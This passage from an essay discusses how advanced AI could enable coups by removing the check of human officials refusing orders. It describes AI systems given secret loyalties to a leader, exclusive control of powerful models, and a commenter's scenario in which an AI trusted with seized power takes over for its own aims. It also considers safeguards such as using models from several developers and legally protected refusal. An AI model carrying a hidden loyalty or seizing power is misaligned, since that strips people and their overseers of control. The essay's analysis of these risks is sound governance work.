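Officials who refused to cooperate helped stop OGAS, but refusal can also help stop a dictator, as it did in Indonesia in 1998. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

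Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. As their summary of *AI-enabled coups* puts it, even dictators today rely on others to keep power, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. The likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects, and the authors think a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They identify three dangers:

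- A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that leader and not to the law.
- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people then trust and use.
- A few people could have sole access to the most powerful AI.

Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, any of whom can stop it by refusing to obey. If each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 do is about 12 per cent. If AI that always obeys replaces 18 of them, the chance rises to 81 per cent. This calculation assumes that commanders decide independently, whereas real ones watch each other, but the plotter would still have fewer people to win over.

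AI would also make a captured administration easier to run. The officers who took over Cybersyn had to question its engineers, but an AI system could explain how it worked to the new rulers and keep running without interruption. A change of regime would therefore be less likely to end the project, but the new rulers would gain a working administration without having to persuade its staff to stay.

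AI could also refuse illegal orders if developers train it to, and it might do so more reliably than human officials, many of whom went along with Robodebt. But if all the AI officials run on the same model, they will probably all refuse or all obey, so a plotter who can retrain that model could make them all obey at once. Using models from several developers would help, as long as no one person can retrain them all.

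Another objection is that plotters would still need people to make arrests and guard buildings, and the Epoch results suggest that AI can't yet replace even ordinary office staff without supervision. This is a good reason to doubt that such a coup could happen now. But a plotter would only have to replace enough of the people whose refusal would matter.

Goldfarb's argument about the spread of AI is also somewhat reassuring. If courts, journalists and opposition parties have systems as good as the government's, they may discover a plot early. How likely this is depends on how far the best public models lag behind the ones developers keep to themselves.

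A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thinks it understates the danger. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power and could hardly use people to supervise it, so the AI could take over instead if it had aims of its own. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one would expose everyone else to it.

The law could protect officials' power to refuse only for the acts a coup depends on, such as detaining people, using force, postponing an election or cutting off a court's access to records. It could require several named people to approve each of these acts, and protect them from dismissal if they say no. Protecting every official's power to refuse would be a mistake, because an elected government needs some way to overrule people like Starovsky's statisticians, who used that power to defend their own agency. The narrower protection would slow the government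 a little in an emergency, but AI could still process pensions and hospital orders.
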